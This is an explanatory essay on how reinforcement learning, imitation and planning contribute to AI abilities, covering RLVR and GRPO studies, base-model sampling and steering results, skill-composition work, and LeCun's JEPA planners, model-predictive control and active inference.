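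One response is to use reward to teach the model how to update itself. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) treats learning from a stream of texts as an RL problem, with a reward that depends on both what the model learns from each new text and what it forgets. The model uses this reward to learn which parts of its weights to change, though the knowledge it stores still comes from the texts.

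*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for models to learn from experience without using reward to update the weights. A model attempts a task several times, with the record of its earlier attempts in its context. A teacher copy of the model then reviews the record and writes what it would do at each point, given how the attempts turned out. The student learns to make these better decisions without seeing the record. This is close to how Karpathy thinks people learn from solving problems.

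On 749 software tasks, the model succeeded 5.3 per cent of the time without help and 76.4 per cent of the time with the record in its context. After distillation, it succeeded 51.4 per cent of the time without the record. Simply imitating the recorded attempts gave 8.0 per cent, and a standard RL method reached 17.7 per cent with 9.6 times as many attempts. The model was tested on the same tasks it had practised, so these scores show that it can retain what it worked out, but not that it can build on that knowledge in a new field.

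The training step is imitation by the definition used here, since the student only copies what the teacher wrote. But the teacher could write something better because it had the test results in the record and, in the software tasks, a successful attempt that the researchers had kept for it to study. Without those results, the teacher would have had only its own judgement of what went wrong.

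## What reinforcement adds to language models

In Gou's experiment, test results helped a teacher model write better examples for its student to imitate. AI laboratories more often use test results directly as reward, a method called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The strongest language models now go through pretraining and then RL, so they learn from both imitation and reward. Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use those it learned from human writing.

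### Training on answers that a program can check

In its simplest form, RLVR starts with a *base model*, which has had pretraining but no RL, and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, writing out its reasoning before its answer. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training changes the weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely, and the model tries the next problem with its new weights.

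A popular algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) decides how strongly to reinforce each attempt by comparing it with the others:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, so RLVR works best when the base model already succeeds occasionally.

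GRPO has no critic and uses the group's average reward instead of a learned value estimate. It gives every token in an attempt the same score, a practice Karpathy criticized. PPO, an older algorithm, does train a critic, which makes it a little more like Byrnes's model of the brain.

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to a base model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The reward depended on the final answer and the layout of the response, not on how the model reasoned. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The model also began to write much longer answers, check its own work and try alternative approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often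 when reconsidering a step.

Nobody had told the model to do any of this, but the base model had been trained on a great deal of human writing, in which people also write "wait" when they notice a mistake. Guo and colleagues conclude that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can unlock it.

### Reweighting the model's own answers

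A short piece of mathematics explains why many researchers think of RL as bringing out what a model can already do. Some versions of RL for language models penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ gives the probability of each answer before RL and π gives it afterwards. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how much each bit of movement costs. At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any further gain. This requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer y, where r(y) is the reward for that answer. Rearranging gives the solution

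π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

So the new probability of an answer is its old probability times a factor that depends only on its reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0.25, the factor is e⁴, or about 54.6, for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Suppose a problem has three candidate answers:

| Candidate answer | Probability before RL | Reward | Probability × factor | Probability after RL |
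|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90% | 0 | 0.90 | 14% |
| Correct, by a familiar method | 10% | 1 | 5.46 | 86% |
| Correct, by a new method | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Reinforcement raises the frequency of the familiar correct answer from one attempt in ten to about six in seven. The new method has the same reward but stays at zero, because reinforcement multiplies the probability an answer already has.

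Real language models don't give any text a probability of exactly zero, so this limit isn't absolute. If the new method started at one in a billion, the same training would multiply its probability by about 8.6, which would still leave it too rare to see. If it were the only correct answer and the penalty were small enough, the formula would let it become almost certain. But the formula describes the ideal result of training, and the model has to produce an answer before reward can reinforce it. At eight attempts per round, producing the new method once would take about 125 million rounds on average.

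The formula also treats each answer as a single unit, whereas models write answers in steps and use similar steps in many problems. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model has a 10 per cent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of writing the whole proof is one in 10²⁰. If training on shorter problems raises its chance on each step to 90 per cent, its chance of writing the whole proof becomes about 12 per cent. The model could already get each step right some of the time, so people can reasonably disagree about whether writing the whole proof is a new ability.

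### How much of the work pretraining does

Byrnes thinks that current language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation. To illustrate this, *Foom & Doom 2* gives some guesses, which he calls somewhat made-up, for the chance that a model correctly answers a request for a difficult proof. They can be converted into bits, where each bit is one doubling of the probability:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits added |
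|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| RL from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3 |
| RLVR | 30% | 5 |

RL from human or AI feedback rewards the model for answers that people, or an AI standing in for them, prefer. In Byrnes's example, pretraining supplies 156 of about 164 bits, or 95 per cent. He puts the share at 99 per cent, which is more than the example supports, but either figure would mean that most of the bits came from pretraining.

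The percentage, however, depends mostly on the starting point. An untrained model choosing at random from 100,000 tokens would write a particular 1,000-token proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. From that starting point, pretraining's share would be 99.95 per cent, although RLVR would have made the same difference as before. And once pretraining has brought the chance of success to 0.1 per cent, later training can add at most ten bits, because a probability can't exceed 1. Many of the first 156 bits also go towards simply writing intelligible mathematics.

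Counting bits is a reasonable way to estimate where a model's knowledge came from, but a poor measure of how useful the model would be without RL. If a model finds a correct proof in 0.1 per cent of attempts, someone would have to go through about a thousand to find one, and would need a way to recognise it. At 30 per cent, they would have to go through three or four. The last bits matter even more in long projects. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step project in 0.6 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed in 90 per cent of attempts, a gain of only about seven bits.

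Byrnes also points out that RL changes a model's weights much less than pretraining does, because RLVR uses most of its computing power to generate attempts and relatively little to update the model. He therefore describes RL as favouring some pretrained patterns over others, though he adds that this might stop being true if laboratories scale RLVR up enough. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that RL already makes up a growing share of training, so evidence from older models may not apply for long. Byrnes had supported his claim there with three papers from 2025, which used different methods to test whether RL adds anything new.

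### Giving the base model more chances

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after RL when both get many attempts. It uses *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is p, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. If RL only made good answers more common, the RL-trained model's advantage should shrink as k grows.

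In one experiment, the researchers applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with about 7 billion weights, using 2,000 competition mathematics problems. They then tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Amount of RL | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

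RL nearly tripled the success rate on the first attempt, but reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. The researchers found the same pattern in other models with up to 32 billion weights, and on programming and visual problems. With many attempts, one base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

Mathematical answers are often single numbers, so a model might get some right by luck in 256 attempts. To check this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one easier test, the base model got 25 problems right only rarely, but for 24 of them at least one attempt had valid reasoning. Luck can't easily explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

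RL can make a model solve fewer problems because it reinforces whatever usually works. If algebra works on most of the training problems, the model learns to try algebra nearly every time, and may stop trying to draw a diagram, even where that would have solved the problem. People can become narrow in the same way after a lot of success with one method.

The decline in the last column may partly reflect overtraining. Between steps 150 and 450, the model's first-attempt score rose 16.4 points on its training problems but only 3.2 points on new ones. Yue and colleagues also found that training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 slightly improved the score when the model was tested with many attempts, although the base model still scored higher when both had enough attempts. They leave open whether much more RL would change the result, and suggest that models may need to interact with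 an environment over many turns to have new experiences.

Newer base models can also do more than their first attempts suggest. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that two recent base models, from the Qwen and Nemotron families, can solve difficult tasks without worked examples, though they succeed infrequently.

### Better answers without any training

A correct answer among 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. The second paper, *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), describes a method called *power sampling*, intended to get better single answers from a base model without RL or a checker. It raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, which makes likely answers much more likely relative to unlikely ones.

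Power sampling takes some account of what can follow each token, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 40 per cent and only one continuation. The second has a probability of 60 per cent, split equally among three continuations. Squaring the probabilities of the openings gives 0.16 and 0.36, so sampling token by token favours the second. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers gives 0.16 for the first opening and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for the second, so power sampling favours the first.

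No program can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the method by revision. The model writes a draft, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The program then keeps or rejects the new version according to how likely the model finds each one. This is how it did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with GRPO training on mathematics:

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
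|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature alone produced about two-thirds of GRPO's improvement in mathematics, and power sampling produced 87 per cent of it. Power sampling also kept the model's answers varied, so it did much better than GRPO when the model had several attempts. Its main drawback is having to generate nearly nine times as many tokens per answer.

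These results suggest that much of the benefit of RL for this model came from stopping it from choosing unlikely continuations. But a method that favours continuations to which the model already assigns a high probability has the same weakness as a majority vote. It would be especially unhelpful for invention, since a new idea is nearly always unlikely until somebody tests it.

### Learning when to use a skill

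In the third paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to turn base models into reasoning models without training their weights. They first sorted a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds by the activity inside the network. These kinds might include checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a pattern of activity that would push the base model towards writing such a sentence.

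The researchers then had the base model solve problems with the reasoning model running alongside. Wherever the two would have chosen different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activity to select which pattern to add to the base model. For four models trained with RL, this closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the base and reasoning models, although it steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. For four models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, it closed only 11 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while imitating a stronger model can add new ones.

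The 76 per cent is an average, and the method did less well on harder problems and with larger models. On the two harder mathematics tests, it closed between 49 and 60 per cent of the gap for the models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Steering raised the largest base model's score on MATH500 from 61.1 to 81.8 per cent, while the RL-trained version scored 95.8. The remaining gap of 14 points could come from skills that RL created, or from skills that a handful of fixed patterns can't reproduce.

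Yue and colleagues also found that training smaller models to imitate DeepSeek-R1 extended the range of problems they could solve. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with RL, which complicates the contrast between imitation and RL. The smaller models might have been learning from DeepSeek-R1's pretraining, the results of its RL, or both.

If RL mostly teaches a model when to use a skill, that is highly relevant to human judgement. Wiles knew how to check a lemma or give up on a method, and the hard part was knowing when to. In Byrnes's model of the brain, too, reward mainly selects among thoughts the cortex can produce, so the evidence that RL adds little to a language model's knowledge doesn't count against his account of people. Language models trained with RL may even be a small example of the division of labour he proposes, in which prediction supplies possible thoughts and reward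 helps choose between them.

### Skills that the base model didn't have

All three papers used base models whose exact training data is unknown. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small model, with 100 million weights, on artificial arithmetic problems, such as working out the number of animals in a zoo from a chain of clues. Each problem needed between 2 and 10 operations. They then applied RL using problems of different lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

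On problems with up to 10 operations, RL made the model's first attempt more likely to succeed but did not help it solve more problems within 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. When the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only sometimes solve, it did solve more problems of that length within 128 attempts. It also solved more with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. Gains reached 42 percentage points. The base model could already perform each operation, and RL taught it to combine more of them.

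Zhang and colleagues think this explains much of the dispute. RL adds little on problems that pretraining already covers well and has few successes to reinforce on problems far out of reach, so new ability appears mainly just beyond what a model can already do reliably. In another experiment, they varied the share of pretraining data that came from a second setting with different surface details. RL couldn't extend the model's skills to that setting when the share was 0.1 per cent or less, but 1 per cent was enough. These are tiny models doing arithmetic, so the exact thresholds may not apply to large ones.

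Other studies have tested whether RL can teach models to combine skills, with mixed results:

- *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on pairs of mathematical skills separately often scored above 69 per cent on each, but mostly failed when a problem needed both. Where a problem required a new kind of strategy, they stayed near zero in most settings.
- *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and could build expressions with shapes they had not seen in training, although some shapes remained difficult.
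- *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that RL could teach models to combine skills if they had first learned each skill well enough.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that this wasn't sufficient. RL extended chains of two sub-problems to chains of three to five, but only if the model had already seen examples of two-part chains. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part.
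- *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems together in pairs for training. A model with 4 billion weights then scored 69.4 per cent on chains of three, compared with 40.3 per cent after ordinary RL. This is an average over single attempts, so it doesn't show whether the base model could have solved the same chains with many more tries.

These studies make it hard to maintain that RL can never take a language model beyond the abilities of its base model. They also suggest that RL usually improves a model in small steps that build on skills it already has. Those steps could still add up to a large improvement. Zhang and colleagues point out that as a model improves, problems that were out of reach become suitable for training, so the process can repeat. However, somebody has to keep supplying harder problems and a way to check the answers, and in a new field the learner would have to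 do both for itself.

### The strongest systems and longer work

The organisation METR estimates AI systems' *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put GPT-5 at 214 minutes. By May 2026, it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't determine how far beyond that the newest systems have gone.

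A system with a sixteen-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, which is two days' work, so it can't be relied on to finish every shorter task. Somebody also has to set each task and decide what counts as completing it. Even a seven-year horizon would therefore not show that a system could have chosen Fermat's Last Theorem for itself, or recognised a promising method long before anyone could check the result.

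Mathematics provides more direct evidence of discovery. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, but OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when a Lean proof is valid, mathematicians need to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and decide whether the result matters. The number of manuscripts doesn't measure their importance, because many routine results can matter less than a single proof such as Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

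Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested research judgement more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. This is a reason not to infer good research from good programming, but two cases can't establish a general limit, and stronger models have come out since. The papers' authors had also spent a long time on their own approaches, which may have made them hard to please.

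OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct its work and set the research priorities. Among the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, more than half still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security.

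All these systems combine pretraining with RL, so their successes don't show how much each part contributed. If the new proofs hold up, they might be due mostly to the mathematics the model had read, its practice at solving problems, or the number of attempts it made. To separate these, OpenAI could give the base model the same problems, proof checker and computing power, and see how many theorems it proved. Testing RL alone would be much harder because, as Yue and colleagues note, there are so many possible texts that a language model starting from scratch would almost never write one that earned a reward.

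The causes of the failures are just as hard to identify. If RLVR rewards a model for solving problems that someone else has chosen, there is no particular reason for it to become good at choosing them. The rejected papers might mean that models need reward for research judgement, or that they need more examples of it to imitate. Rewarding research judgement would be slow, because a laboratory might wait years to find out which questions were worth asking, and then get only one result per project. Byrnes thinks the brain copes with such delays by using a critic, which GRPO lacks, to judge ideas along the way.

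## Planning towards a fixed objective, and active inference

A planner might not need a critic if it has a good enough model of the world and a fixed way of scoring outcomes. It can predict the outcome of each option and choose the one that scores best. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposes this as a better foundation for machine intelligence than RL. Active inference, a different approach that began as a theory of the brain, leads to a similar kind of planner.

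### Predict, score, act and replan

Engineers have used *model-predictive control* (MPC) since the 1950s. The controller predicts the outcomes of several possible sequences of actions and scores each sequence. It carries out only the first action of the best-scoring sequence, observes the result, and plans again.

Suppose a room is at 16 °C and the owner wants it at 20 °C. The heater warms the room by 2 degrees in an hour, and the room cools by 1 degree in an hour when the heater is off. A controller that looks three hours ahead has eight sequences to compare. These are the best four:

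| Heater over the next three hours | Predicted temperatures | Cost (total degrees away from 20) |
|---|---|---|
| On, on, off | 18, 20, 19 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| On, on, on | 18, 20, 22 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |
| On, off, on | 18, 17, 19 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| Off, on, on | 15, 17, 19 | 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 |

The controller turns the heater on. If someone opens a window and the room only reaches 17 °C, it makes a new plan from that temperature. Replanning corrects for much of what the model failed to predict, and the way the controller scores a plan never changes. This is planning without RL, even if the controller has to learn how fast the room warms up.

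### LeCun's argument

LeCun points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving program may need thousands of attempts to learn by RL that it will skid if it takes a bend too fast. The teenager already knows enough about how objects move to predict the skid. He thinks people and animals get most of this knowledge by watching, and that machines should too, because a reward is only a single number, while a few seconds of video contain a huge amount to predict.

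LeCun also wants the machine to calculate its own cost. If a robot's cost is the square of its distance from its charger, a robot 3 metres away has a cost of 9. If it knows the formula, it can work out that moving towards the charger lowers the cost by about 6 per metre. If it receives only the number 9, it has to move and see whether the number goes up or down. LeCun says this makes his design closer to MPC than to RL.

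In a section headed "Reward is not enough", he replies to Silver and colleagues that reward would have a relatively minor role in such a machine, because prediction would train most of its weights. I think he is right about the amount of learning. But as with counting bits in a language model, that amount doesn't measure how much reward affects behaviour, because a signal that adds very little to a machine's knowledge of the world can still determine how it uses the rest.

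The design has two ways of acting. In the slower one, an actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results, a cost module scores them, and the actor revises the sequence. In the faster one, a policy network reacts to the situation without looking ahead. The policy network can learn to imitate the actions that planning produces, so a skill that once required planning becomes quick.

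LeCun's world model is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor estimates the representation of what comes next. The model therefore doesn't have to predict every leaf on a passing tree. Training can easily fail by giving every image the same representation, which makes every prediction correct but useless. Much of the technical work on JEPAs goes into preventing this.

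### What V-JEPA 2 could do

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tried part of this design on real robot arms. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the representation of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict how the representation would change when a robot arm moved. They trained this second network on less than 62 hours of video of people controlling an arm remotely. The video included both successful and failed attempts, without rewards or task descriptions.

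To give the arm a task, the researchers show it a picture of the finished result. The planner scores each movement by the distance between the representation the model predicts and the representation of the picture, where a smaller distance is better. In each round, it scores 800 random movements, keeps the best, and samples new ones close to them. After ten rounds, the arm moves, and the planner repeats the process with a new view of the scene. Choosing each movement took 16 seconds.

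The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that had learned by imitation from more than a million recordings of robots:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
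| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Strangely, the arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing an object than at just grasping it. Some of this could be luck, since there were only 20 attempts per task, but the researchers also gave it more help with the longer task. Besides the final picture, they supplied one of the arm gripping the object and another of the object near its destination, and the system switched from each picture to the next after a fixed number of movements. The planner looked only one movement ahead, and a movement could cover at most about 13 centimetres, so people had done the rest of the planning when they chose the pictures.

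### Why looking further ahead is hard

A planner with ten options at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ sequences to consider. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. Looking one step further would multiply the time by ten.

Prediction errors also compound. Suppose each predicted step has a 98 per cent chance of being accurate enough for the next prediction to build on. A 20-step prediction is then accurate enough about two-thirds of the time, and a 200-step prediction less than 2 per cent of the time. Replanning after each action helps with small errors, but it can't help a planner that chose the wrong direction because its distant predictions were too inaccurate to be useful.

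Planning only a short way ahead fails when the best route starts by moving away from the goal. For example, to put a cup on a shelf, a robot whose empty gripper is near the shelf must first move away to fetch the cup. If it plans one step ahead by comparing predicted images with an image of the goal, every useful movement may make the match worse. There are three main ways to deal with this, and most successful systems combine them.

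### Breaking a task into subgoals

A planner can divide the twenty steps into four stages of five. If it considers ten possible subgoals for each stage, it has 10,000 (10⁴) outlines to compare. Filling in each stage then means checking 100,000 (10⁵) sequences, or 400,000 for all four. A computer can check the total of 410,000 almost instantly, but the planner will miss any route that passes through none of its subgoals.

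*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) applies this idea to the V-JEPA 2 robot. The researchers added a second world model, which predicts the results of longer stretches of movement and summarises each stretch in four numbers. Both models learn only by prediction. The second model's planner chooses a route to the final picture, and the first state along that route becomes the goal for the original planner.

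Given only the final picture, the original planner never succeeded in picking up and placing a cup or a box. With the extra level, it succeeded in 70 per cent of 50 attempts with the cup and 60 per cent of 50 with the box. Its success rate at opening and closing drawers also rose from 30 to 70 per cent. The machine could therefore find the kind of intermediate goal that people had previously supplied.

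The method also compared well with RL in Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. When the goal was 75 time steps away, planning with subgoals succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for planning without them and 20 per cent for the best of three RL methods. This supports LeCun's claim that a predictive model can handle new goals that a learned policy handles badly. It doesn't show that planning beats RL in general, because the RL methods learned from recordings and couldn't practise the task.

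Both levels in that system share one representation, which can be a disadvantage. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gave each level its own, as LeCun had proposed in 2022. Each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below, and tends to drop whatever it can't predict that far ahead. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze. The lowest level represented the position of the robot's legs, but higher levels mostly kept its location, because the legs move back and forth much faster than the robot crosses the maze.

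A planner with one level succeeded 18 per cent of the time. Success rose to 39 per cent with two levels and 73 per cent with three, but fell to 63 per cent with four. Part of the improvement came from a better measure of distance. At the lowest level, nearly everywhere outside the goal's surroundings seemed about equally far from it, so the planner had little to guide it. At higher levels, the measured distance fell smoothly along the corridors towards the goal. But this change worked much better when combined with subgoals. Using the most abstract measure of distance without any subgoals gave only 22 per cent success in the three-level model, and using subgoals with one shared representation gave a little over half of the full system's success.

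The researchers also found a case in which training the model on prediction alone failed. They used videos of real robot arms in many different rooms. The room stays the same throughout a clip, so it is very easy to predict, while the arm is harder. The model represented the room but not the arm, and its plans were no better than keeping still. The researchers fixed this by also training it to identify which movement had taken place between two moments. With this change, adding a second level improved its plans, but the researchers only compared the plans with recorded human movements and did not run them on a robot.

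Information that is easy to predict isn't always important, which could be a serious problem in research. An encoder that keeps whatever changes slowly might learn a lot about which journals publish number theory but discard an odd fact about one elliptic curve. In the case of the arm, the researchers knew it was important and could add a training signal to make the model represent it.

Other designs choose what to represent in different ways. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) divides a scene into objects and reports an overall success rate of 86.1 per cent on four kinds of robot-arm task, compared with 35.2 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1. Changing only the predictor raised V-JEPA 2.1 to 58.3 per cent, so dividing the scene into objects doesn't account for the whole gain.

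Each level of a planner has to learn from recordings at least as long as the stretches it predicts, which limits how far adding levels can extend its plans. H-JEPA did badly on Push-T with three or more levels, probably because most of the recordings were too short. The four-level version could use only 14 per cent of the training data available to the one-level version. The higher level of the V-JEPA 2 planner learned from stretches of up to four seconds. If each new level looked twice as far ahead, about 26 more levels would reach seven years. To predict the results of seven years' research, the top level would need many records of projects that long, and would still have to predict discoveries that nobody in those records had made.

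### Learning what to try

A planner can also learn which options are worth considering. If a network narrows ten options to two good ones at each step, there are 2²⁰ possible twenty-step sequences, or about a million, instead of 10²⁰. LeCun's policy network can do this by providing an initial plan, which the planner then improves.

*FF-JEPA* (2026) describes a system that learns from demonstrations to propose subgoals, without needing a record of the demonstrator's actions. It doesn't need a picture of the goal either, because the demonstrations show what people normally do next. In preliminary tests on Push-T, it performed well on long tasks where planning without subgoals failed.

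This is imitation learning, so the proposals will rarely include anything the demonstrators didn't do. A planner can partly overcome this limit by combining familiar steps in unfamiliar ways and checking the predicted results, but it can only choose from the steps that are proposed.

### Learning what lies beyond the horizon

The third way is to search a few steps ahead and then estimate the value of the position reached, as people may do when planning turns into habit. With ten options per step, a five-step search has 100,000 sequences. The planner scores each by

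r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V(s₅)

where the first five terms are the rewards predicted along the way, γ is the discount rate, and V(s₅) is the estimated value of everything after that. If V were perfect, the planner would need to look only one step ahead. If V is poor, it has to search further.

Two well-known systems learn V from reward. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020), searches through imagined moves without being given the rules of the game. Its world model learns to predict rewards, the value of each position, and which moves are worth searching, rather than what the board will look like. TD-MPC2, from Hansen, Su and Wang (2024), is closer to MPC. It plans a few steps ahead for simulated robots and uses temporal-difference learning to estimate the value of what comes afterwards.

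MuZero is unlikely to model details that don't affect its score, because it learns what is relevant from reward. But most of what it learns is tied to that score, whereas a JEPA can accept a new goal without retraining if its representation happens to include what matters for that goal.

A learner can acquire something like V without a task reward. *VJEPA* (2026), which is separate from V-JEPA 2, describes a proposal to shape a representation so that the distance between two states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other. The higher levels of H-JEPA seem to learn a rough version of this in mazes. The method works when a learner has seen many routes through similar territory, because it can then learn how far apart places are before anyone chooses a destination. When Wiles started work on Fermat's Last Theorem, he had no earlier route to it from elliptic curves to learn from.

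### Whether LeCun's own design is RL

LeCun's 2022 design includes a critic too. Its cost module has two parts:

total cost = intrinsic cost + the critic's estimate of future intrinsic cost

The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and never changes. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the machine and breaking built-in rules as examples of what raises it. LeCun also suggests hunger for electricity when the battery is low, curiosity, and discomfort at human pain. The critic is a network that learns to predict these costs.

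The critic learns from memory by comparing its cost estimate for a past situation with the intrinsic cost that followed. If a robot's battery once went flat far from its charger, the critic raises its cost estimate for being that far away, and the planner becomes less likely to choose actions that lead there. LeCun says this is similar to how the critic learns in A2C, a standard actor-critic RL algorithm.

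A cost is a reward with the sign changed, and LeCun's complete design uses it to update estimates of value, so the design is model-based RL by the definition used in this comparison. He might object that RL normally treats reward as an unknown signal from the environment, whereas his machine computes its own cost and can calculate how to reduce it. That difference is important for engineering, but the textbook framework also allows an animal to compute its own reward. The JEPA robots have no critic that learns estimates of value from cost, so they are non-RL planners. They have only handled short tasks with a goal that somebody else provided.

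The complete design is much closer to Byrnes's model of the brain than the slogan "reward is not enough" suggests. Both combine prediction with hard-wired drives and a learned critic. Byrnes's main complaint, in his post *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, is that the hard-wired part poses the same unsolved problem as writing a reward function. Even with empathy listed as one of the costs, an engineer would still have to work out how to compute it.

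### Active inference as a theory of the brain

Active inference comes mainly from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, perception and action are two ways of making the brain's predictions agree with what it senses. If someone expects to be at a comfortable temperature but feels cold, she can revise her belief about how warm the room is, or she can put on a sweater. According to the theory, the brain does both to reduce a quantity called *free energy*, which is never lower than surprise, defined as −log p(observation). The brain has a built-in expectation of being warm, rather than a reward for it, and acts to make that expectation come true.

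Describing preferences as expectations can be confusing, because people often expect things they don't want. A hungry man with an empty cupboard expects to stay hungry, even though he wants to be full. Active inference therefore uses one probability distribution for what the agent thinks will happen if it follows a plan, and another for what it would like to observe. The second is called a prior expectation, but it functions as a preference.

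With a suitable choice of preferences, almost any behaviour can count as minimising free energy. To test active inference, researchers therefore have to fix the preferences in advance or test a more specific prediction, such as that animals should seek information as well as rewards. Monkeys' dopamine neurons respond to information about upcoming water, which fits this prediction but fits equally well with RL in which information is rewarding.

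### Active inference as an algorithm

As an algorithm, active inference resembles MPC with a particular cost. The agent predicts the results of each plan and chooses the one with the lowest *expected free energy*:

G = expected value of −log p̃(o) − expected information gain

Here o is what the agent will observe, and p̃(o) is the preferred probability of observing it. The first term, the goal-seeking part, is low when a plan probably leads to preferred observations. The second, the information-seeking part, measures how much the agent expects its beliefs to change.

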